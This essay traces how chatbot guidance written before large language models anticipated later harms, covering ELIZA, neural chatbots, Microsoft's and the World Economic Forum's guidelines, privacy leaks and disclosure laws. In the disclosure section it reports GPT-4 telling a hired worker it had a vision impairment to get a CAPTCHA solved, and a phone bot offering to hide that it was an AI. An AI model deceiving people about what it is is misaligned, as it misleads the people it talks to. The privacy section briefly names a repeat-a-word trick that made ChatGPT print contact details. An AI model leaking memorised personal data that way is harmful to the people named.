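# What chatbot guidelines written before large language models foresaw, and what they missed

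## Early chatbots and the guidance written for them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The first famous one, ELIZA, ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. For the next fifty years, most chatbots did narrow jobs, such as answering customers' questions or booking appointments. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions on almost any subject.

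By that date companies and public bodies had published a good deal of guidance, meaning advice, principles or rules for people who build or deploy chatbots. This guidance can be read as a set of forecasts. For example, the rule that a bot should pass a conversation it can't handle to a human is based on a prediction that such conversations will occur and hurt someone. It also assumes that the system can detect when one is happening. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the chatbot produces its replies, and chatbots have done that in three quite different ways.

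### Pattern matching

A rule-based chatbot matches the user's words to patterns and returns scripted replies. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program handles it as follows:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. "You" is a keyword.
2. It tries the templates filed under that keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and the program cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
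3. It takes a reassembly rule filed under the template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), and puts the third part of the sentence where the 3 stands.
4. It types WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched, because the sentence has no "me". The program would then have tried a looser template, (0 YOU 0), which comes last because it matches any sentence containing "you". Keywords can also have a rank, so that an important word late in a sentence takes priority over a trivial one near the start.

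ELIZA also has a little memory, which *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) describes in two parts. First, each template can have several reassembly rules, which the program uses in turn, so a user who keeps typing "sorry" gets "Please don't apologize" and then "Apologies aren't necessary". Second, the program stores remarks that contain the word "my" and brings one back when the latest input fits no template. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. ELIZA brought up the boyfriend because "Bullies" matched no template, though the reply reads like insight.

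Historians have since complicated the story of the program, but not of its method. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) notes that the recovered original code lacks several features of the 1966 description. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum did not mean to build a chatbot, and the ELIZA most people knew was a copy Bernie Cosell wrote in another programming language, Lisp. Cosell worked from the published paper, so the paper is still the right guide to what later builders imitated.

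For a designer, the important fact is that the script is data, separate from the program. A writer can add a line, delete a line or replace the whole thing, and ELIZA had scripts in Welsh and German by 1966. Every word of a reply comes either from that script or from the user's own sentence. A writer can proofread the script. The user's words are the only part that nobody has checked, and a template will hand back an ugly sentence as readily as a harmless one. Weizenbaum controlled the setting too. He had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can answer "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. (He later became a severe critic of what people read into such exchanges.)

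### Learning from Twitter and Reddit

Writing rules for every subject is impractical, and around 2015 researchers began training neural networks on recorded conversations instead. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) contrasts this approach with earlier systems, which covered narrow domains and required extensive manual engineering. Its model learned from IT helpdesk chats in one test and from film subtitles in another.

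Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, used Twitter. They collected 127 million three-part exchanges from the summer of 2012, each with a context *c*, a message *m* and a response *r*. They kept 29 million and trained their networks on 4 million of those, with no scripting. The network estimates how probable a response is, one word at a time:

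p(r | c, m) = p(r₁ | c, m) × p(r₂ | r₁, c, m) × p(r₃ | r₁, r₂, c, m) × …

Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the responses that people actually gave. In this first study the network only ranked candidate replies that other programs had produced, but the same formula lets a model write a reply from scratch by choosing a likely first word, then a likely second word given the first, and so on. The formula rates a reply by how likely somebody on Twitter would be to post it. It has no term for accuracy, manners or what would be good for the user.

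The early neural chatbots that followed differed mostly in size. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) described a Microsoft model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, about 1.8 billion words. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 762 million for the largest DialoGPT.

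A designer of such a bot has no script to edit, but can choose the training data and has some control over how the model picks its words. Zhang and colleagues removed from their training data replies that contained phrases from a large blocklist of offensive language, and whole sections of Reddit that were likely to be offensive. The model still produced toxic replies now and then, so they did not release the code that turns the model's probabilities into text.

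*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely a chatbot's output follows its training data. Automatic detectors classed 0.63% of a Twitter dataset as hate speech and a further 3.63% as offensive. The researchers then trained a standard dialogue model on the same data. When the model drew its words at random according to their probabilities, 0.65% of its replies were classed as hate speech and 4.06% as offensive, close to the rates in the training data. When it searched for the most probable reply instead, the figures dropped to 0.01% and 0.21%. The detectors were crude (one classed the programmers' phrase "killing a process" as hate speech), so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the difference between the two settings is large.

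The designer cannot predict from either setting what the bot will say next. Henderson and colleagues told a film chatbot "Inside Out is really funny", and it replied that it could not stop laughing. When they left one letter out of "Inside", it replied that it had not really found the film funny.

### Following instructions

LLMs began as larger models of the same kind. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, a 2022 survey, lists OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 175 billion parameters, nearly seventy times as many as Meena. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in text from the web, not specifically in conversations, and by default it continues whatever text it receives. It might answer a question or follow it with more questions, as on an exam paper.

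Two further stages of training turn such a model into an assistant. In the first, people write examples of instructions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The second is preference training, which adjusts the model towards the replies that people rate higher. In its usual form, raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second network learns to give each reply a score *s* that predicts their choices:

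P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to pick either, and if one leads by two points, they should pick the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. The chatbot is now trained to produce what a rater would choose instead of what somebody might have posted. Neither is the same as what is true or good for the person asking.

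Developers also gained a new tool, a block of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can use it to tell the bot, in plain English, to discuss nothing but pizza. Unlike ELIZA, which has only its script to reply with, an LLM can depart from these instructions. It has learned to follow instructions most of the time, and it has learned to follow the user's instructions as well.

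| What the designer wants | Rule-based chatbot | Early neural chatbot | LLM with preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| To correct one bad reply | Edit the line in the script | Filter the data and retrain, or block certain words | Change the written instructions, retrain on new examples or ratings, or block the output |
| To keep the bot to one subject | Write no rules for other subjects | Train only on conversations about that subject | Instruct it, and train it to decline the rest |
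| To know the replies in advance | Read the script | Sample replies and hope that the sample is typical | The same, over a far wider range of subjects |
| To notice when the bot is lost | Check whether any pattern matched | No built-in signal | No built-in signal, and the wrong answers are fluent |

### Microsoft's ten guidelines

Microsoft's *Responsible bots* came out on 14 November 2018. Lili Cheng, a corporate vice president, announced it on Microsoft's blog for the partners and customers who kept asking the company how to design chatbots and virtual assistants that people would trust. The ten guidelines, in the order in which Packt Hub, a site for programmers, reported them and in shortened wording, are:

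1. State what the bot is for, and take special care if it will affect things like health, education, jobs or money.
2. Be open about the use of a bot, and about its limits.
3. Hand the conversation to a human when it goes beyond the bot's competence.
4. Respect cultural norms, and guard against misuse.
5. Make the bot reliable.
6. Treat people fairly.
7. Respect users' privacy.
8. Keep their data secure.
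9. Make the bot accessible, to people with disabilities among others.
10. Accept responsibility for what the bot does.

Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, a training module for developers, restates the list more bluntly. Its version of the fourth item is to make sure the bot "isn't accidentally evil", and doubly sure that users cannot make it evil.

These bots managed calendars, checked the weather, took pizza orders and dealt with customers. Cheng advised that a bot should stick to what it is designed to do, so a pizza bot should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. This advice is easy to follow with a scripted bot, which can't discuss religion unless its designer writes something about it.

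A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* showed the guidelines applied to an assistant that emails potential customers to find out whether they want to buy anything. Before building it, the marketing team wrote down its tasks and the unusual cases it might face. The assistant flagged a conversation for a person when it could not work out what the customer wanted, or when the customer asked for something that nobody had programmed in advance. One such case was a student who wanted to learn about a product but not buy it, whereas an LLM would have answered the student. Both triggers depend on the bot having a fixed list of things it can handle.

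Microsoft was thinking of more than scripted bots. Cheng listed Zo, a social chatbot, among the products the company had learned from, and Microsoft had shut down another, Tay, in March 2016 for offensive posts. In its explanation of guideline five, the company acknowledged that AI systems are probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong, and it asked developers to keep measuring. *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, another page of Microsoft's training module, says that confining a bot to its intended task will only "reduce, but not eliminate" trouble. The company also called the guidelines a work in progress and said they were not legal advice. Even so, most of the remedies were designed for bots whose possible responses a person could inspect before release.

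Narrower manuals of the same period made the same assumptions. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, included bots in the Lightning Design System's *Design Guidelines*, apparently in an edition of spring 2020. It wrote the advice for bots that handled retail service, health information and frequently asked questions, and included details such as when a bot should show a picture of the product.

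### Chatbots RESET

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) deals only with healthcare. The Forum began the project with Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings in January 2020 and published the result that December. Between those dates, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control both began using chatbots to answer questions about Covid-19, which made a modest project on governance more urgent.

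RESET stands for Reveal, Escalate, Substitute, Explain and Track, which were the organisers' first thoughts on what a responsible bot requires. The finished framework has ten principles: safety, efficacy, data protection, human agency, accountability, transparency, fairness, explainability, integrity and inclusiveness. It lists 75 recommended actions under these principles for developers, healthcare providers and regulators. The Forum sorted chatbots into four types by risk, from those that give out office hours (Type I) to those that propose a treatment plan (Type IV), and marked each action as optional, suggested or required for each type. A developer building a symptom checker could look up which actions applied to it, which Microsoft's ten headings did not make possible.

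The Forum had a mixed view of how chatbots work. It described them as programs loaded with rules or trained on data, and expected that users might soon be unable to tell them from people. But it also listed consistent replies from curated information as a benefit of chatbots, and said the Covid bots made little use of their AI so that the information would stay consistent. Under one action, providers test the bot against its dialogue flow, the chart of what it replies at each point, and check after each update that nothing has broken. This test makes sense when the same question always gets the same reply, but an LLM that picks its words partly by chance may pass it once and fail it the next time.

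### Research warnings

Papers and books of the same years described further risks without turning them into rules for builders. These research warnings should be treated separately from guidance, because a developer in 2019 could have followed all ten of Microsoft's guidelines without hearing of a danger well known to the few hundred people who read papers on dialogue systems. If a harm appears only in a research warning, somebody foresaw it, but the advice that reached builders did not cover it.

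The paper by Henderson and colleagues is the main early example. The researchers, from two universities in Montreal, wrote for people who develop dialogue systems that learn from data. The paper covers bias, odd inputs, privacy, safety, reproducibility and the special problems of bots that learn by trial and error from live users. To test privacy, the researchers hid ten pairs of secret phrases among 10,000 exchanges from a technical support forum and trained a model on all of them. Given the first half of a pair, the model produced the second half with nearly 100% accuracy, except where the secrets consisted of words common in the rest of the data. The paper makes recommendations, so it comes close to being guidance, but most of them propose further research that a company preparing to launch a bot could not have carried out.

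*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) was written for researchers who had built a neural chatbot and had to decide whether to release it. "E2E" means end-to-end, where one network does everything from reading the message to writing the reply. The paper covers chit-chat bots such as DialoGPT and Meena, and sorts the dangers into three effects: the bot starts the offence, goes along with the user's, or gives unsafe advice in an emergency. It offers a framework for deciding about release and a set of automatic tests, but no repairs for the models. The tests can find some faults but cannot prove that none are left.

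This paper deserves less credit as a forecast than Henderson's because it came later. GPT-3 had been out for about a year, and Dinan and colleagues cite it, along with the first criticism of LLMs. Like others writing in 2021, they could examine an early example of what they were predicting. The Forum's framework also came out some months after GPT-3, but the project started before GPT-3's release, and the bots it describes are symptom checkers and appointment schedulers.

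*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, published in December 2021 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is another late entry, useful mainly for comparison. It lists 21 risks in six groups: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-computer interaction, and damage to jobs and the environment. The group on human-computer interaction deals specifically with conversation, including people who trust a humanlike system too much and systems that exploit such trust. Because the list concerns language models from the outset, it is little evidence of what anyone could foresee from ELIZA or a pizza bot. It does show roughly what informed people could foresee a year before ChatGPT, when the new kind of model already existed. Harms missing even from this list were hard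 to foresee, while those on it but absent from the guidance of 2018 and 2020 may have become visible only once LLMs existed.

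## How to grade a guideline as a forecast

The forecast in a guideline lies in the reason for it. If a company advises builders to delete phone numbers from training data, it must expect that a bot trained on those numbers could reveal them. With H for the harm and R for the precaution, the advice amounts to a pair of claims about probability:

- P(H | no R) is high enough to worry about.
- P(H | R) is much lower.

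A grade has to cover whether the predicted harm occurred, whether the recommended precaution works, and whether the reason for it was sound. A guideline can correctly predict a harm but recommend a precaution that doesn't prevent it, or recommend a good precaution for a bad reason.

### Three questions and four grades

Each comparison between early advice and a later problem asks:

1. Did the text name the harm?
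2. Did it identify the cause?
3. Does its remedy still work in a chatbot that runs on an LLM?

| Answers | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes to all three | Foreseen |
| Yes to one or two | Partly foreseen |
| No to all three | Missed |
| The text recommended the very practice that causes the harm | Reversed |

A remedy works if applying it to an LLM chatbot would prevent most of the harm without making the chatbot useless. Proofreading every reply before launch was a sound precaution for scripted bots, but it fails this test because an LLM has no list of replies to proofread.

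The "partly foreseen" grade follows a practice from research on technology forecasting. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 predictions about the weapons of 2020, made mostly in the 1990s. Ten experts scored the predictions, most of which needed only a true or false. But a forecaster might have expected a technology to do two things when it ended up doing one, so the experts could also award about a quarter, a half or about three quarters of a point. They sometimes disagreed, as on a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, where six experts gave half a point and one gave nothing. Grades for chatbot guidelines can be disputed in the same way, so the reasons for a grade matter more than the label.

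Each grade should also record whether the text was guidance or only a research warning, and its lead time, the years between the text and the first prominent case of the harm in an LLM chatbot. Lead time matters because forecasts get harder with distance. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study in which forecasts for the next ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and forecasts for eleven years or more only 14%. (A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 counted as a success if the event came between 2007 and 2013.) Microsoft's guidelines preceded ChatGPT by only four years, but the technology changed fundamentally in that time. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) quotes Collingridge's 1982 principle that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. If that is even roughly right, a warning from the era of scripted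 bots deserves more credit than the same warning from 2021.

A warning about something that has already happened deserves less credit as a forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Individually, neither group did better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay two years before it published its guidelines, so a warning in 2018 that users would provoke a bot into offensive posts was useful to builders but mostly extended a trend.

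### Hindsight and vague wording

Anyone who knows how things turned out can find a prescient sentence in a large enough pile of documents. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, criticizes most arguments about long-range forecasting for relying on selected examples. Believers list a few predictions that came true, and skeptics list a few that failed badly. A grader can avoid this by starting from the problems that LLM chatbots went on to cause and searching the early documents for each one, including the problems they turn out not to mention.

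Grading a guideline also requires a list of problems to check it against, and public incident databases can supply only part of that list. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 incidents from two such databases. Both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appear in them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations define and categorise incidents inconsistently, which makes incidents hard to compare. A list of chatbot harms therefore has to draw on experiments and surveys as well as news reports.

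The study by Li and colleagues also shows how hindsight can inflate a score. Only one of the 41 harms on their final list was missing from the literature they had reviewed. This overstates the literature's foresight, because they began with two existing lists of harms, one of which had already been tested on reported incidents. A strict cut-off date helps reduce this problem, and for early guidance the cut-off is ChatGPT's release.

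Vague wording is harder to grade. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Ethics guidelines have this problem badly. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) compared 150 recorded incidents with the three most common principles in a set of 84 guideline documents (transparency, fairness and avoiding harm) and found that all three matched the incidents. It paired "avoiding harm" with injuries from robots and self-driving cars, but that principle would have fitted any entry in the database. Wei and Zhou judged the rules "too theoretical and vague", and thought that people often know them without knowing how to apply them. LLMs can also be too generous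 when they assess such documents. When researchers used them to classify about 1,000 governance documents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, they found that the models gave too much credit for coverage wherever a document used governance language.

Kott and Perconti threw out vague statements such as "growing role of information". Doing the same with guidelines would make the guidance as a whole look better than it was, because much of the advice builders received was vague. It is better to keep vague guidelines and credit them only with what a reader at the time could have learned from them. For example, the heading of Microsoft's seventh guideline, on respecting users' privacy, applies to a hacked server, a sale of customer lists and a bot that recites a stranger's address. Nobody in 2018 could have told from the heading which of these to prepare for, so the heading alone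 gets no credit for predicting any of them.

### False alarms and the prevention problem

Starting from harms that occurred has a cost, which is that warnings of harms that never occurred drop out of sight. Statisticians distinguish two measures:

recall = harms that someone foresaw / all harms that occurred

precision = warnings that came true / all warnings

The four grades measure something like recall. They can't show how far to trust a typical warning from 2018, and the two measures can differ widely. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. In computing and communications, though, about 80% were correct, according to Kott and Perconti. Someone who worked backwards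 from the computers of 2000 would have found mostly correct forecasts.

The 2022 tournament avoided this trap by fixing its questions in advance, so its results could show errors in both directions. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green hydrogen and carbon capture. The superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Chatbot guidelines have no such list of questions and usually give no dates, so a warning that has not come true may still do so. A grader can only mention prominent warnings that have not come true, and the grades do not measure precision.

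The prevention problem is different. If builders follow good advice, the harm doesn't happen, and the advice looks like a false alarm.

| | The harm appeared | The harm did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Builders ignored the advice | Supports the warning | Counts against the warning |
| Builders followed the advice | Counts against the remedy | Either the advice worked or there was no danger |

Incident databases contain little about cases in which precautions worked. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The organisations' own monitoring had caught only 24 of them, and journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the rest. The paper notes that the database probably misses many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone outside heard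 of them.

For the same reason, a rising number of incidents doesn't show that advice was useless. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) concluded that ethics frameworks and engineering tools had "done little to slow down the rate" of incidents. That may be true, but AI use was also growing quickly, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the frameworks.

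Comparing organisations that took a precaution with those that didn't is a better test, though not a clean one. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of the monitoring that EU law requires in 87.5% of the incidents caught internally and 5.3% of the others. As they point out, companies that monitor their systems may simply be better run in general. (To some extent the result is also built in, since the coding used the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring.)

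The most useful evidence is in the top row of the table, which covers bots whose builders skipped a precaution and experiments in which researchers deliberately left one out. Cases where builders followed the advice and nothing went wrong should count neither for nor against it.

### Ten secrets and 9.4 billion messages

The privacy test by Henderson and colleagues in 2017 was an experiment of this kind. They imagined a voice assistant that hears its owner ask for the lights to be turned on, keeps recording while the owner answers the phone, and picks up a password. If the manufacturer later trains a model on the recordings, a stranger might be able to extract the password from it.

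The researchers hid ten pairs of phrases, each a five-word trigger and a five-word secret, among the 10,000 forum exchanges. They tried three sorts of phrase: random identifiers that occur nowhere else, ordinary English words, and words from the forum itself. Only the phrases made of forum words were hard to extract.

This happens because training such a model raises the probability of whatever reply followed each message. Only one reply follows a unique trigger, so no other example makes a different reply more likely, whereas a trigger made of common words resembles many messages that had other replies. Passwords and account numbers are about as distinctive as text can be. Being rare did not protect the secrets, which made up less than 0.1% of the data.

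The experiment was small, and the attackers knew the exact trigger, which a real thief usually would not. It proves that such a leak is possible, without showing how often one would happen. Henderson and colleagues were also tentative about remedies. They suggested that future researchers might find two of them useful: automatic anonymisation, which strips out identifying details before training, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any outcome S,

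P(S after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(S after training on D′)

Let S be "the model prints this password", and let D′ be the dataset without the recording that contains it. A model trained on D′ would print the password perhaps once in a billion tries. With ε = 0.1, a model trained on the full dataset can print it at most about 1.1 times in a billion. Developers get this guarantee by adding noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. The guarantee weakens when information is repeated. If the same phone number occurs in 100 records, the factor e^0.1 becomes e^10, or about 22,000.

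A much larger test came three years later, when the South Korean firm Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (or Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the country's privacy regulator found that the company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of two of its other apps, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The regulator also found that the company had put 1,431 messages, with some first names and places still in them, on a public code-sharing site.

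In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages it had used. The central finding was that users had not properly consented, because nobody could have guessed from the phrase "New Service Development" in the apps' terms that their messages would go into a chatbot. A civil court in Seoul agreed on 12 June 2025. *South Korea*, a summary of the case by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court also rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that the training was scientific research. The court awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that the company had appealed.

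Luda only partly fits the 2017 warning. Scatter Lab skipped the anonymisation that Henderson and colleagues had suggested, and people's private conversations ended up in a public product. But Luda chose its replies from a store of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties instead of writing them, so it could repeat someone's words simply because they were on file. Differential privacy would not have protected those stored messages. Henderson and colleagues also had not discussed consent, which was the regulator's main issue. The warning does not seem to have reached many researchers. Dinan and colleagues, writing a few months after the scandal, put leaks of personal information outside their main scope and cited Luda as a bot that users could provoke into unsafe replies.

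LLMs later matched more closely. Researchers have extracted names, contact details and long verbatim passages from several of them. Larger models tend to memorise more, and models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. In late 2023, one group got ChatGPT to print real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

Henderson and colleagues named the harm and identified its cause, but the remedies are weaker. Automatic anonymisation catches phone numbers and email addresses fairly well, but it misses people who can be identified from the surrounding story, and a general-purpose chatbot can't do without names altogether. Differential privacy reduces accuracy and gives the least protection to repeated text, which LLMs are most prone to reproduce. Both help, but neither would prevent most of the harm without sacrifices that developers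 of general-purpose chatbots have been unwilling to accept. The grade for this research warning, which had a lead time of six years, is "partly foreseen".

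## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Microsoft, Salesforce and the World Economic Forum all advised telling users that they are talking to a machine, as did people who were worrying about robots before most companies had a chatbot. Their reasons differed. A notice can stop people from being fooled without making the bot any less persuasive or harder to grow fond of.

### The rule and the reasons for it

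In the second of its 2018 guidelines, Microsoft asked developers to be open about using a bot. Lili Cheng, who announced the list for Microsoft, explained that users should know they may be talking to a bot "instead of – or in addition to – a person", and that bots make mistakes. The reason was commercial, because people won't use technology they don't trust, and a bot that breaks a customer's trust damages the company behind it.

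Salesforce's manual, the Lightning Design System, has the most practical detail. It recommends that a bot introduce itself as a bot in its first message, to establish trust and set expectations. The bot should have a logo or a robot for a picture, and preferably not a name like Erika or Ada. The manual even advises against the words "Live Chat" on a loading screen, because they suggest a person. Salesforce's usage policy required customers to disclose their bots anyway. The manual also recommends a pause between messages, partly to give people time to read and partly to make the exchange feel more natural. The default pause in Salesforce's software was 1.2 seconds, and the manual advises a longer one for bots that send several large chunks of information.

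Microsoft's *Writing for bots*, an undated style guide, suggests that the bot call itself a virtual support agent, which is fairly close to the human job titles that Salesforce warned against. It adds that the notice can be brief because customers usually know they are chatting with a bot. If so, most bots were easy to recognize, and the disclosure rule made little difference in customer service at the time.

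The transparency principle in RESET, the World Economic Forum's healthcare framework, requires that users know "at all times" whether they are dealing with an AI, a human or a combination of the two. A bot does not have to disclose its limits if its purpose requires withholding them, but the principle makes no such exception for disclosing that it is a bot. Developers should also give the bot a persona that is clearly not human.

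The older texts were aimed more at preventing exploitation. In September 2010, a group of British academics and other experts met to write rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The five rules first appeared online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them. Under the fourth rule, nobody should design a robot deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

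The group gave the example of a robot toy whose owner becomes attached to it. The manufacturer then claims that the toy has needs, which cost money. The group didn't mind a robot seeming intelligent, as long as its owner could "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really was. They thought the best protection was to remind people that the intelligence was artificial. They also found this rule the hardest to word and were unsure how to carry it out, though their ideas included bar codes and a public register. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the academics saw the greatest moral hazard in robots' charisma and in people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines, both of which companies and governments could exploit.

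Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a law. The name refers to a British act of 1865 that made someone walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's version has two parts:

1. Designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else.
2. The system should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, worried that a machine could impersonate someone we trust and trick us into obeying it. He also worried that people would overestimate what machines could do and cause accidents, and that they would become attached to machines or even fall in love with them. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Walsh thought this answer set a dangerous precedent, although few people, if any, took Siri for a human.

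Walsh answered the objection that the law was premature by arguing that people credit machines with abilities they don't have, and so would be fooled long before machines could really act like humans. He also argued that a technology is most dangerous when it is new, and accepted that society might repeal the law once AI was commonplace. He conceded that the law had drawbacks, since a robot that passes for human might make better interactive fiction or, more controversially, a better companion for an elderly person.

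### Google Duplex

Google tested the rule in public on 8 May 2018, when it played an audience of developers recordings of Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to make bookings. Duplex booked a haircut and a restaurant table, and the people who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that Google had trained its neural network on anonymised phone conversations and confined it to a few narrow tasks. Google had also added "hmm"s and "uh"s to signal that the system was still processing, and these made conversations sound more familiar to people in user studies. Leviathan and Matias called transparency important, but promised only to experiment with the right approach.

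The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added these noises to deceive the person on the line, and that the audience had cheered. Two days after the demonstration, Google replied that it was designing Duplex with disclosure built in. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) welcomed the reply but thought the company should have shown the disclosure along with the technology.

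Duplex soon began its calls by identifying itself, but it kept its "umm"s. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* quotes Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, explaining that when Google tried a plainly digital voice, many people hung up and more bookings failed. The columnist, David Pogue, concluded that nobody needed to worry about deception any more.

Disclosure ended the deception in the narrow sense, because the receptionist now knew that a machine was calling. But the humanlike voice still affected her as Google intended. Google had adopted the second part of Walsh's law, that a machine should identify itself, and rejected the first, that it should be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake it for a human. Most LLM chatbots make the same compromise, with a label on the screen that identifies them as machines and a warm, fluent conversational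 style in which they call themselves "I".

The dispute also exposed a gap in the companies' guidelines, which dealt mainly with customers who had opened a chat window. The person using Duplex knew it was a machine, but the receptionist didn't know and had never chosen to use it. An early LLM case was similar. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that during a safety test GPT-4 had asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

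### From advice to law

California passed the first of the main disclosure laws four months after the Duplex demonstration. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) applies only when someone uses a bot online intending to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication. The purpose must also be to sell something or influence a vote. The law probably would not have covered Duplex, both because it used the telephone and because it told the truth about the booking. The conditions reflect what legislators feared in 2018. According to ABTL (2019), a publication for California's business trial lawyers, a Senate analysis of the bill pointed to the more than 131,000 Twitter messages that Russian agents had published around the 2016 election.

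By 2025 the law looked too narrow. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) analysed a bill that would have required every bot to disclose what it was before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The committee described a test in which the magazine *WIRED* had a phone bot from the company Bland AI make a mock call from a dermatologist's office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it said it would hide this when told that the patient might feel uncomfortable. It reversed its answer only when the tester asked it to think about its ethical standards. A scripted bot would have kept to its introduction. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill got no further than a Senate committee, which held it on 29 August 2025.

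Three newer laws go further than the 2018 act, each in its own direction.

| Law | In force since | Which bots | What users must be told | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | 1 July 2019 | Online bots that mislead people to make a sale or sway a vote | That it is a bot | No penalty in the act itself |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | AI companions | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
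| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | That it is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors are always told, and reminded every three hours | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | That it is an AI, at the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

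Article 50 is the closest to the early guidelines, because it covers ordinary customer-service bots as well as companions. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). The EU had postponed penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not under Article 50, as *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) pointed out to small businesses that might have missed the difference. The maximum fines, reported in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026), are large enough to matter even to a big company.

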